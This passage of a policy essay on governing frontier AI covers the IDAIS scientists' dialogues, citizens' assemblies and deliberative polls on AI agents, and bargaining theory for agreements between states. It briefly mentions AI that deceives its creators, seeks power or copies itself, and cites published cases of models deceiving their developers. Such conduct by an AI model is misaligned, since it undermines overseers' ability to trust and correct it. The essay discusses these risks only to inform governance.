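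The risk analysis has critics. An immunologist quoted by AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, thought it included too little about how immune systems might respond and which drugs might work. British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Settling these points by direct experiment would require making the organism.

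### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. A nonprofit, the Safe AI Forum, organises them. Each meeting has ended with a public statement:

| Meeting | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
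| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements for AI emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety evaluations, and red lines that an international body would help to verify |
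| London, April 2026 | Joint action by states against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the London signatories expected people with minimal technical skill to gain within a year some of the cyberattack abilities that states have.

These talks reach governments by several routes. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that participants in Beijing presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". Bengio also has a route through his posts at the UN Panel and the *International AI Safety Report*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names three other IDAIS signatories, Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, among the leaders of China's AI safety institute.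 Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a government publication, lists at least three people who had signed IDAIS statements.

It is much harder to show that these people changed a policy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on AI deception eight months after participants at the Shanghai meeting discussed the same subject. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, made a forecast similar to the London one, that advanced hacking abilities would reach the public within twelve months (Quartz, 2026). In both cases the officials could have drawn on the same public evidence without hearing of IDAIS. The WHO text on mirror life is far better evidence, because it cites the article it relies on.

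Xiao, of Tsinghua University, writes that experts in IDAIS and other Track II talks have already discussed many of the technical questions that the two governments now face. She considers the remaining obstacle more political than technical. If she is right, further statements of principle from scientists will add little until the governments are willing to use them.

### Who attends and who can check

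Critics object that the participants select themselves. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement, 21 had signed an earlier one. Agreement in such a group is weak evidence of opinion in the field. If half of a field's 1,000 scientists are worried about a risk, and 4% of the worried and 1% of the rest attend a meeting, the meeting will have 20 worried scientists and 5 others. An evenly split field will then appear to be 80% in favour of action.

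The organisers can reply that they are offering arguments, whose strength does not depend on how many people hold them. This reply works well for mirror life, because the authors published their evidence at length and invited others to refute it. IDAIS publishes shorter statements, so outsiders have less to examine and must rely more on the signatories' reputations.

Some participants also depend on the firms or states concerned. Signatories of IDAIS statements include the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance, a researcher at Anthropic and staff of CAICT, a Chinese state research institute. Pugwash had a similar problem with its funder, Eaton. He was friendly with Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anticommunists a reason to attack the conferences. When the scientists dropped him, they struggled to pay their bills,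 and the American branch took in only $21,000 in 1964.

The method also depends on these ties, because a scientist whom no government or company trusts has nobody to brief. IDAIS lists its signatories' posts, so readers can at least see many of the ties. Some signatories have also asked for rules that would bind their own employers, such as the mandatory evaluations in the Shanghai statement. That counts in their favour, though asking poses little risk to an employer while no government is about to impose the rule.

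Outsiders cannot check what anyone said in these talks, which is the hardest objection to answer. The public knows only from the organisers that Chinese officials were enthusiastic in Beijing. Privacy protects candour, but Asilomar managed with much less privacy. Its organisers taped the sessions and admitted 16 reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Any speaker could ask for the tape to stop, but none did. A Chinese scientist who disagrees with her government in front of foreigners takes a greater risk than an American biologist who disagreed with his colleagues, but organisers can still publish the arguments and disagreements without names. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue published a joint summary of their four meetings of Chinese and European experts, *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on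 the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (CISS, 2026).

### Open science and closed laboratories

The biologists could rely mainly on open science. At Asilomar, the people who knew most about recombinant DNA were in the room and free to describe their experiments. When they lacked an answer, usually nobody else had it either. The mirror life report could likewise draw on published work on immune systems and bacteria to assess the danger, so a critic with a library and the right training can check its reasoning. Asilomar achieved nothing on the Soviet weapons programme, the exception where a state held the facts.

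Firms and security agencies hold much of the relevant knowledge about frontier AI. Bengio and Yao can discuss published examples of models deceiving their developers, but not test results they have never seen. So participants in a meeting modelled on Asilomar could agree on things AI must never do and still not learn whether a model already does them.

Pugwash is the closer precedent because its scientists could work out how sealed instruments might monitor a test ban without sharing weapon designs. AI scientists could design tests, common formats for reporting incidents, or devices for monitoring data centres, and publish the designs for both governments to examine. They would still need developers to run the tests and states to admit the devices, just as the Pugwash scientists needed Khrushchev and Kennedy to agree on inspections.

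The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* proposes a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need closer scrutiny. The forum would include people who have seen the unpublished results, but their employers' confidentiality terms would still bind them unless the companies agreed in advance what their staff could disclose there.

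## Citizens' assemblies and other public deliberation

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Unlike the diplomats, scientists and company executives who take part in talks on AI because of their jobs, assembly members have no employer's model or government's position to defend. But most of them know little about the subject at first, so the people who inform them can strongly influence the result.

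### How an assembly works

A typical assembly has six stages:

1. Organisers invite people at random. Most decline, so a second draw among those who accept fills quotas for age, sex, education and region. A quota for opinion can keep enthusiasts from taking most of the seats.
2. Members read or watch briefing material.
3. Experts and people the issue affects give evidence, and members question them.
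4. Members talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who makes sure that everyone can speak.
5. The assembly drafts recommendations and votes on them.
6. The authority that asked for advice replies, ideally with a reason for each recommendation it rejects.

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by James Fishkin of Stanford University, participants answer the same questionnaire before and after deliberating, and a control group answers it twice without deliberating. Participants do not make joint recommendations. If support for a rule rises from 40% to 60% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group, taking part accounts for about 15 points. In a 2019 poll of more than 500 American voters, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying for legal residence fell from 79% to 40%. To learn whether the discussion or the briefing changed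 people's minds, organisers would need another group that received the briefing but never met.

### A hundred people from the whole world

Suppose organisers draw 100 people from the world's population, with the same chance for everyone. A country with a share *s* of the population can expect 100 × *s* seats, and its chance of getting none is (1 − *s*)¹⁰⁰. The organisers of the first global assembly, on climate in 2021, drew 100 places weighted by population, with a cap for the largest countries. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, list the population shares and the seats each country received, and the two middle columns follow from the formula:

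| Country | Share of population | Expected seats | Chance of no seat | Seats in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.2% | 18.2 | Almost 0 | 18 |
| United States | 4.26% | 4.3 | 1% | 5 |
| Germany | 1.05% | 1.1 | 35% | 1 |
| South Korea | 0.66% | 0.7 | 52% | 1 |
| Belgium | 0.15% | 0.2 | 86% | 1 |
| Singapore | 0.07% | 0.1 | 93% | 1 |

The seats in 2021 went to 49 countries and territories. Singapore got one by luck, since it could expect a seat in only about one assembly in 15. Japan and Mexico, each with more than 100 million people, got none. Neither did Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change.

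A sample of 10,000 would include about seven Singaporeans, but 10,000 people could not work on one text together. Organisers can also reserve seats for small countries, which gives their citizens a better chance of being selected than people elsewhere. For AI, a proportional draw would at least depart from the present distribution of power, since the United States and China together would have about 23 of the 100 seats, far below their share of AI computing power.

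### Five options for AI

Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, worked with practitioners in mid-2024 on how the public could deliberate on AI across borders. Davies presents the resulting options in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and summarises five of them in his *OpenGovHub discussion*. Organisers have since tried some of them. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives* describes a student assembly at the 2025 Paris summit and the plans of a new Global Coalition for Inclusive AI.

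| Option | How it would work | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels comment on a scientific report or a summit's agenda, and delegates present their views | In part: nearly 70 students deliberated at the Paris summit |
| Global assembly | People chosen by lot worldwide deliberate together, and anyone can hold a local assembly alongside | Climate in 2021 and food in 2026, but no known case on AI |
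| Distributed dialogue | Partners hold local discussions to a common plan and combine the results | An earlier project on the internet, in 77 countries; the coalition planned one on AI for 2025–26 |
| Collective intelligence | Large numbers of people give and compare views online | The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues |
| Commissioning body | An expert group pays existing assemblies to take up questions about AI | No known case |

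The coalition also planned a deliberative poll of 10,000 people from more than 100 countries. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies and three co-authors, 2026) proposes connecting local assemblies to the UN Global Dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Officials would commit in advance to "docking points", where they would hear and consider the assemblies' findings. For the first Dialogue, in 2026, the co-chairs invited written submissions and held consultations online and in person.

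### Two global assemblies

The 100 members of the 2021 climate assembly met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. An organisation near each of 100 places recruited four to six candidates, and a second lottery chose one from each place so that the group would resemble the world's population. On paper, the group matched the population even in its opinions, with about 60% of members considering climate change a global crisis, close to the target of 59%.

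Recruitment was less random than these figures suggest. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and candidates, but Curato and colleagues found members who were friends or colleagues of their recruiters. Pandemic lockdowns prevented door-to-door recruitment in many places, and one recruiter in a Latin American city said approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous.

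Members also voiced a narrower range of views than their answers before the assembly suggested. Although 40% had said that climate change was not a global crisis or that they did not know, nobody denied climate change in the discussions the evaluators analysed. Some of the 40% may have accepted that the climate is changing without calling it a crisis. Many members treated the assembly as a class and the facilitators as teachers, and the experts were hard to question because they appeared in recorded videos. The evaluators conclude that the assembly was better at collective learning than at deliberation. They interviewed mainly disadvantaged members, and their lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory groups, but they still criticised the assembly.

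The assembly's successor, on food and climate, ran from January to March 2026. Its 105 members came from more than 60 countries, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) reports that they held 14 three-hour online sessions. This time the draw slightly favoured poorer and more vulnerable regions. Members agreed on 22 calls to action, each with at least 85% support. One calls for tying at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to sustainable practice.

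In Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, an organiser, reports that support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the assembly. Wilson writes that nobody engineered the shift. He may be right, but the figure isn't proof, because a one-sided choice of experts could have moved members just as far. An independent evaluation and a control group would make the figure much more informative.

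### Polls and dialogues on AI

Developers began to sponsor public deliberation on a large scale in 2023. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. These projects are now mainly of historical interest because they dealt with chatbots rather than agents that act for their users. Meta's forum had 1,545 participants, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's polling team. Meta asked them what principles should guide how chatbots give advice and interact with people, Democracy Technologies reports. Stanford researchers, including Fishkin, published the results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

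In November 2025, Stanford ran a deliberative poll on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India participated. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to these if agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess them. Stanford planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

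The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, consults people in many countries through its Global Dialogues. A typical round asks about a thousand people to answer questions online and react to one another's answers. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round, developed with the Stanford forum, on how far people would trust AI agents. Such rounds are quick and can show which statements have support across countries. But participants do not spend hours questioning experts and each other, so the results are closer to a survey than to an assembly's considered judgement.

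### An AI mediator

Deliberating in small groups limits how many people can take part, because somebody has to combine what the groups say. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could do this. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. The model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these rankings as votes and showed the group the leading drafts. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the model revised it.

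The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The human mediators were participants without professional training, so the comparison does not show that the AI would beat an experienced facilitator. The language model dates from 2022, so the study is also a poor guide to what AI mediators can do now.

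However, a group can reach agreement without deliberating well. The system did not check facts, so if every member wrongly believed that outsiders had tested a model, it could have summarized their views fairly and repeated the mistake. The online platform for Stanford's polls uses an automated moderator to manage turns to speak, which gives the AI less influence over the content than a system that writes the group's conclusions has.

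### Who controls what members hear

The people who frame the question can exclude an answer before anyone argues for it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither invites participants to say that firms should not release agents until outsiders have tested them. The food assembly's question was what changes, "if any", people should make, so members could choose none. Organisers can go further by letting a separate panel of citizens revise the question and by leaving time for subjects that members add.

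Briefing material can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. A safeguard that blocks 95% of dangerous requests also lets one in 20 through, and readers may react differently to the two descriptions. Academics and civil society groups vetted the 2025 forum's material for balance and accuracy. One of these groups, the Collective Intelligence Project, was also the forum's partner. Organisers could let critics write some of the briefing, and publish all of it before the first session so that outsiders have time to object.

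If a developer has withheld a test result, members cannot learn it just by hearing a balanced set of rival advocates. Organisers, like a scientific panel, can publicly ask whoever probably holds the information, so that members at least know when they vote that some of the evidence is missing.

Whoever chooses the experts has similar power. In 2021 a single committee of nine advised on the assembly's question, its experts and its learning materials. The committee gave less room to "degrowth", the idea that rich economies should shrink, because it preferred action possible within five years. Curato and colleagues think this may explain why assembly members hardly discussed degrowth. It would be safer to give these jobs to different people, let each opposing side name some experts, and let assembly members call others and question them live.

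A sponsor can influence an assembly without altering the briefing, by paying for discussions of chatbot manners but never of company secrecy. Organisers who hope for another contract may also avoid embarrassing the sponsor. Several funders could instead pay in advance into a common fund controlled by an oversight board of supporters and critics. The contract should guarantee that the results are published, whatever they are.

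AI tools that summarise discussions can leave out views without members noticing. Suppose three of 20 groups want developers to publish their safety tests, but the tool keeps only themes that at least five groups raised. The summary will omit the demand even if the tool applies its rule correctly. Organisers should publish the tool's code, its instructions and the anonymised contributions, run another developer's model on the same material, and let members correct the summary. Publishing the code helps outsiders find the five-group rule, but it does not explain every choice a language model makes. An assembly on rules for Google should therefore not depend on Google's model to report the assembly's views.

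### Can citizens judge the unknown?

A fair criticism of citizens' assemblies is that randomly selected citizens may be unable to weigh trade-offs that experts do not yet understand. Nobody knows how capable AI agents will be in three years, so an assembly that sets a precise limit on computing power will probably set a bad one.

But estimating a risk is different from deciding whether to accept it. Although assembly members have no special insight into the chance of harm, they have as much authority as experts to judge how bad it would be to lose a job or have a medical record stolen, and how much delay in useful products they would accept to avoid such harms.

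Members can also make conditional recommendations, such as requiring human approval for an agent's payments until independent tests show a low error rate. Participants in the 2025 forum similarly tied riskier uses to safeguards. Such advice stays useful longer than a fixed limit, but someone still has to run the tests and report the results honestly. The assembly might also need to meet again if AI develops in a way its members did not foresee.

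### Mandate and results

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens who must accept an assembly's conclusions defer blindly to people they did not choose. Selecting members who match the population in age and education does not resolve this objection, because two people of the same age and education can want opposite things. Defenders of assemblies usually reply that they should only advise. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended allowing abortion, and 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care that followed from another assembly, although the government had changed the proposed wording.

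The world has no referendum that could confirm or reject a global assembly's advice. John Dryzek, in his foreword to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, argues that an assembly should be compared with the other ways citizens can take part in global governance, such as UN consultations and campaign groups based mostly in rich countries. That comparison is a good reason to hear an assembly alongside them, but not to let its members decide for everyone else.

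Sponsors may also ignore the results. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) studied nearly 300 public deliberations for *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), and had data on implementation for 55. Public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these cases, and none in 11%. These figures may overstate how often authorities follow advice, because those that did had more reason to keep track of it. Many of the cases were also local, and a local measure such as replacing a bus route is easier to carry out than regulating a company based abroad.

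In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the 2019–20 climate assembly "without filter". Several of the 149 proposals are now law, but the government weakened or dropped many others, and the assembly's members gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. Global assemblies have had even less influence. Curato and colleagues found that the 2021 assembly established a presence at the UN climate conference in Glasgow but struggled to influence negotiations. Brazil, which held the presidency of the 2025 conference, backed the 2026 assembly, and Wilson writes that governments must now decide whether to listen.

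### When a firm asks the public

A company controls its product, so it can act on public advice faster than a government can, or decline to act on it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, reports that the public's list overlapped with the company's own by about half. A model trained on the public list showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's list, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude that did not mention the experiment.

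Abiri, a law professor, concludes that Anthropic ignored evidence that democratic input works. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because it comes from one comparison using an older model, and a sample of Americans cannot represent users in dozens of countries. But he is right that Anthropic could consult the public and then write its own rules without explaining how it had used the answers. In its account of the 2025 forum, Meta likewise calls consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect, but does not promise to follow the results.

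A legislature can bind every developer, including those that refused to take part, and voters can replace its members, whereas a firm can bind only itself and can change its policy or decide which products the policy covers. Anthropic's constitution does not cover some specialised models, and the company told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted lawful use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri notes that these limits rested on a contract, and argues that legislatures and treaties should settle such questions. Public authority also needs limits, since in this case a government wanted the restrictions removed.

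The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law came closer to informing a public authority. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado considered proposals in the law. With only 52 people, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the state's lawmakers would need a larger sample to rely on it. They could commission a larger poll, promise to reply by a fixed date and use their legal powers to seek answers that participants could not get from developers on their own. No authority can do all of this for the whole world, so a global assembly on AI would have to obtain such promises from governments one by one.

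## Finding terms that every party can accept

Panels and assemblies can advise, but only governments can sign an international agreement, and none of them has to. Terms that all of them could accept meet two conditions, which economists call individual rationality and Pareto efficiency. Individual rationality means that each party does at least as well as under its outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Pareto efficiency means that no change to the terms would help one party without hurting another.

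Many different agreements can be acceptable to every party. Suppose common safety rules would create benefits worth 10 in total for two states, a leader in frontier AI and a follower. Without an agreement, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. They could accept a split of 9 for the leader and 1 for the follower, or 5 and 5, or 2 and 8, because neither would be worse off than without an agreement. But moving from one split to another would help one state only at the other's expense.

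Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* finds that states setting rules for broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing disagreed about which of several efficient arrangements to choose, and that their interests and relative power explain the outcomes. Better information does little to settle such a dispute, since two states that agree safety rules would bring them a joint benefit of 10 units still have to decide how to divide it.

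### The Nash bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed four conditions for singling out one agreement. The agreement should be efficient, and it should give the same to parties in identical positions. It should not depend on the units in which a party measures its benefits. It should also stay the same if other options are removed. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options.

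If the leader gets *x* and the follower gets 10 − *x*, the product is

(*x* − 2) × (10 − *x* − 1) = (*x* − 2) × (9 − *x*)

This is 10 when *x* is 4 and 6 when *x* is 8. It peaks at 12.25 when *x* is 5.5, so the leader gets 5.5 and the follower 4.5. Each gains 3.5, half of the 7 that the agreement adds to their outside options. If the leader's outside option rises from 2 to 4, the agreement adds only 5, so each state gains 2.5 and the split becomes 6.5 and 3.5. The leader's share rises by 1, half the increase in its outside option.

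Nash assumed that each side knows the other's position. In talks on AI, the leader may be the only one who knows how well it would do alone. If its outside option is worth 2 but it convinces the follower that it is worth 4, it gets 6.5 instead of 5.5. It might claim, for example, that its developers can make their models safe without help, which the follower cannot check without the test results. The follower can exaggerate too, perhaps by hinting at a secret programme. If the leader claims an outside option of 6 and the follower claims 5, they appear to need 11 between them. The talks fail, although an agreement would have left them better off by 7 in total.

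A state can also make real improvements to its outside option, for instance by building more data centres before the talks begin. Raising its value from 2 to 4 at a cost of 0.8 benefits the leader, because its share rises by 1, but leaves the two states together 0.8 worse off.

Many people would call the result unfair. The follower loses one unit when the leader's outside option rises, even though its own needs and its contribution to the agreement haven't changed. If a state is behind because it is poor, its poverty also reduces its share of the agreement. Nash's conditions don't include need or past injustice, so his solution is a better guide to what two equally skilled bargainers might settle on than to what they ought to do. An even split would still be acceptable to the leader when its outside option is 4, because it would get 5, though it could probably bargain for more.

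Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions also leads to a single solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. If the outside options are again 2 and 1, but the follower has too few engineers to gain more than 4 from any agreement, Nash's split stays the same, because it gives the follower a gain of only 3.5. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, each side gets about 64% of its largest possible gain, which is 4.45 for the leader and 2.55 for the follower. A country with few engineers is unlikely to think that fairer, and states that know which formula favours them will argue for it.

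### When each side hides its limit

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any procedure could keep exaggeration from blocking mutually beneficial deals. A seller knows what it would cost her to give up an object, and a buyer knows what it is worth to him. Each knows only the range in which the other's figure lies. The ideal procedure would be voluntary, so nobody would enter it expecting to lose. It would need no outside money and would complete every deal in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

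Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no such procedure exists if the two ranges overlap and every figure within them is possible. Their result covers haggling, sealed bids, mediation and anything else the parties might try. Any procedure has an equivalent in which both sides report their figures to a coordinator and have no reason to lie, so it was enough to prove that no procedure of this kind works.

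A simple example shows the difficulty. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both sides will report honestly if the seller receives the buyer's reported value and the buyer pays the seller's reported cost, because neither can then improve their own price by misreporting. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, the seller receives 0.6 and the buyer pays 0.4. Somebody else has to supply the remaining 0.2, which is the whole gain from the trade. This subsidy averages 1/6 over all pairs of buyers and sellers, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller average would be enough.

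Without a subsidy, the best procedure completes a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. In one simple procedure that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found for this game, a seller with cost *c* asks for 2/3 × *c* + 1/4, and a buyer with value *v* offers 2/3 × *v* + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a deal would have gained them 0.2 in total. If the seller's cost were 0.3, she would ask for 0.45 and they would trade.

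Every combination of cost and value can be drawn as a point in a square with sides of length 1. The value exceeds the cost in half of the square, so 50% of all possible deals are worthwhile. The best procedure completes only the deals in which the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. These form a triangle whose two shorter sides are 3/4 long, and whose area is (3/4)² ÷ 2 = 9/32, or 28% of the square. The average gain falls proportionally less, from 1/6 to 9/64, so the parties still capture 84% of the possible gain, because the lost deals are the least valuable ones.

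A cruder method does nearly as well here. If an outsider fixes the price at 0.5 and each side accepts or refuses, only 25% of the possible deals go through, but they produce 75% of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) found more generally that the parties lose at most half of the possible gain to private information when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

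### From traders to states

The seller might be a state with a leading developer, and the object for sale a promise that the developer will not use a new model for its own research until outsiders have tested it. The state knows roughly how much of its lead it would lose. Other governments know how much the promise is worth to them, and can offer access to their markets or a concession on another subject in return. If the state overstates its loss and the others understate the promise's value, the talks may fail as they did at 0.4 and 0.6. An observer could easily conclude that the two sides' interests were incompatible.

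The figures of 28% and 84% follow from assuming that all costs and values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so they are not estimates for AI. The impossibility depends on conditions that talks among states only partly meet. One is that neither side can prove its cost or value. If inspectors could show that the leading state's cost is at most 0.4, and the others could show that the promise is worth at least 0.5 to them, a price of 0.45 would suit everyone. Disclosure and verification can therefore make an agreement possible, as well as inform it, even when they only narrow the range of possible costs and values.

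Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that one side's figure reveals nothing about the other's. A test result showing that a model is dangerous would break this assumption, because it would affect both what the leading state would lose by waiting and what others would gain. If that state agreed too readily to hold a model back, other governments might infer that the model was worthless and offer less, or that it was dangerous and offer more.

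*Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of studies showing that trade in a market approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. But few states could offer restraint at the frontier, and its benefits would reach every country, including those that paid nothing. Each country that benefits therefore has a reason to understate what the restraint is worth to it and leave others to pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention a related impossibility result for such public goods.

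The analogy is weakest in assuming that the deal is voluntary. A trader who refuses keeps what she has, but a powerful state can threaten a weaker one with sanctions if it refuses. Such threats may produce more agreements, but they do so by making refusal worse for the weaker state. States also have more options than the two traders, who either exchange one object or don't. Governments can agree to partial restraint and bargain over several subjects at once.

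### Linked issues and side payments

Linking two issues can produce an agreement when neither would succeed alone. Imagine that the leader could promise to notify the follower of serious incidents, and the follower could open its market to the leader's models:

| Measure | Effect on leader | Effect on follower |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reports incidents | −2 | +5 |
| Follower opens its market | +4 | −1 |
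| Both | +2 | +4 |

Both states gain from the package, although each measure on its own would leave one of them worse off and that state would refuse it. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) gives international agreements as one case of bargaining over connected issues under private information, and notes that money is central to most such negotiations, as it is in mergers and labour contracts. But governments trading concessions often have no unit as convenient as money.

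Negotiating issues as a package can also discourage states from exaggerating how much each issue matters to them. If ten issues are open and each state may call only three of them vital, a state that uses a claim on a minor issue loses protection on something it cares about. The rule works only if the issues are of similar importance, and a state with one overriding concern, such as its military lead, would have little reason to accept it.

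Large packages tend to contain terms that some members dislike. For example, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property lets members exclude plants from patents, but the next sentence requires them to protect plant varieties by patents or some other effective system. According to *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004), states that opposed plant patents may have accepted this awkward provision because they thought it was the best they could get within the whole deal.

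Side payments are more direct. Under the Montreal Protocol, a fund financed mainly by rich countries covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. With frontier AI, much of the early restraint would fall on the richest states, and poorer ones have little to pay them with. It makes more sense for rich states to compensate countries that accept common rules or give up plans for frontier models of their own.

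Shared access to AI is an obvious thing for the leader to offer because the recipient may gain 3 units of value while the leader gives up only 1. But the leader can withdraw access, as happened in June 2026 when an American order cut off Anthropic's foreign users. If a government sees a 30% chance of losing access without compensation, the offer is worth only 2.1 to it. Handing over the model's weights would remove that risk but make theft easier.

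Payments raise the problem of private information again. If compensation depends on the cost each state reports, states that hope to receive money or avoid contributing will report high costs. A flat payment removes this temptation, but it overpays states with low costs and fails to attract those whose costs exceed it.

### Stages, drafts and mediators

States can commit in stages, starting with an easy step, such as a common format for incident reports, and moving on to outside testing and then to limits on what developers may do. Each stage gives them evidence about the burdens involved before they move to the next. A state that finds the reports harmless may worry less about outside testing. But a leading state can also accept the easy stages, take credit for cooperating and stop before the stage that would require it to give something up. Writing the later stages and their dates into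 the first agreement makes stopping more visible.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models states that first negotiate a deal and then have to enforce it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more reason to keep the agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms. For example, a state might get 3.5 a year from an agreement if it signs now, or 4.5 a year if it refuses to sign for two years. It would lose 7 by waiting. If the agreement would end five years from now, the better terms would gain the state only 3 over the remaining three years, so it should sign now. If the agreement would end 20 years from now, they would gain it 18, so it should wait. A short first agreement therefore reduces the reward for delay, though it also weakens the incentive to comply.

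Agreeing before anyone knows who will benefit can also help. If two parties start with half of an object each, private information need not prevent an efficient outcome. In the case with figures between 0 and 1, the party that reports the higher value can buy the other's half for a third of that value. Neither party knows beforehand whether it will buy or sell, so it cannot tell whether exaggerating would help or hurt it. Governments are in a somewhat similar position when they write rules for what a state must do after a future AI incident, because they don't know whose developer will cause it, although the states with the most developers can make a fair guess.

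With a single negotiating text, one person or small team writes a draft, asks every party what is wrong with it and revises it. The parties accept or reject the whole text only at the end. American mediators used this method with Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. Delegations don't have to defend rival drafts, and criticizing a paragraph commits a government to less than making a counter-offer would. The method also gives the drafter a lot of power. In the example with outside options of 2 and 1, both states would accept a final text that gives the leader 8, and both would accept one that gives it 3. Consulting technical experts and publishing each draft would at least let smaller delegations see what the drafter had changed, and for whom.

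A neutral mediator can ask each side in private for the least it would accept, and tell them only whether an agreement is possible. The parties still have a reason to overstate that minimum, so confidentiality alone does not get the mediator around Myerson and Satterthwaite's result. The mediator can do better if it has something to add, such as money or the right to check claims.

A mediator with its own interests may do harm. Myerson and Satterthwaite also examined a broker who controls the only channel between buyer and seller and tries to maximize his own profit. He arranges a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/2. Such trades occur in 12.5% of all possible cases and produce half of the possible gain. A government that brokers a deal on AI might similarly insist on a role for its own companies. The parties can protect themselves by keeping other channels open.

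### Consensus or a majority

Once a text exists, the voting rule determines who can stop it. With 193 states all voting for or against, the numbers are:

| Rule | States needed to adopt | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection from any of the 193 | 1 |
| Two-thirds | 129 | 65 |
| Simple majority | 97 | 97 |

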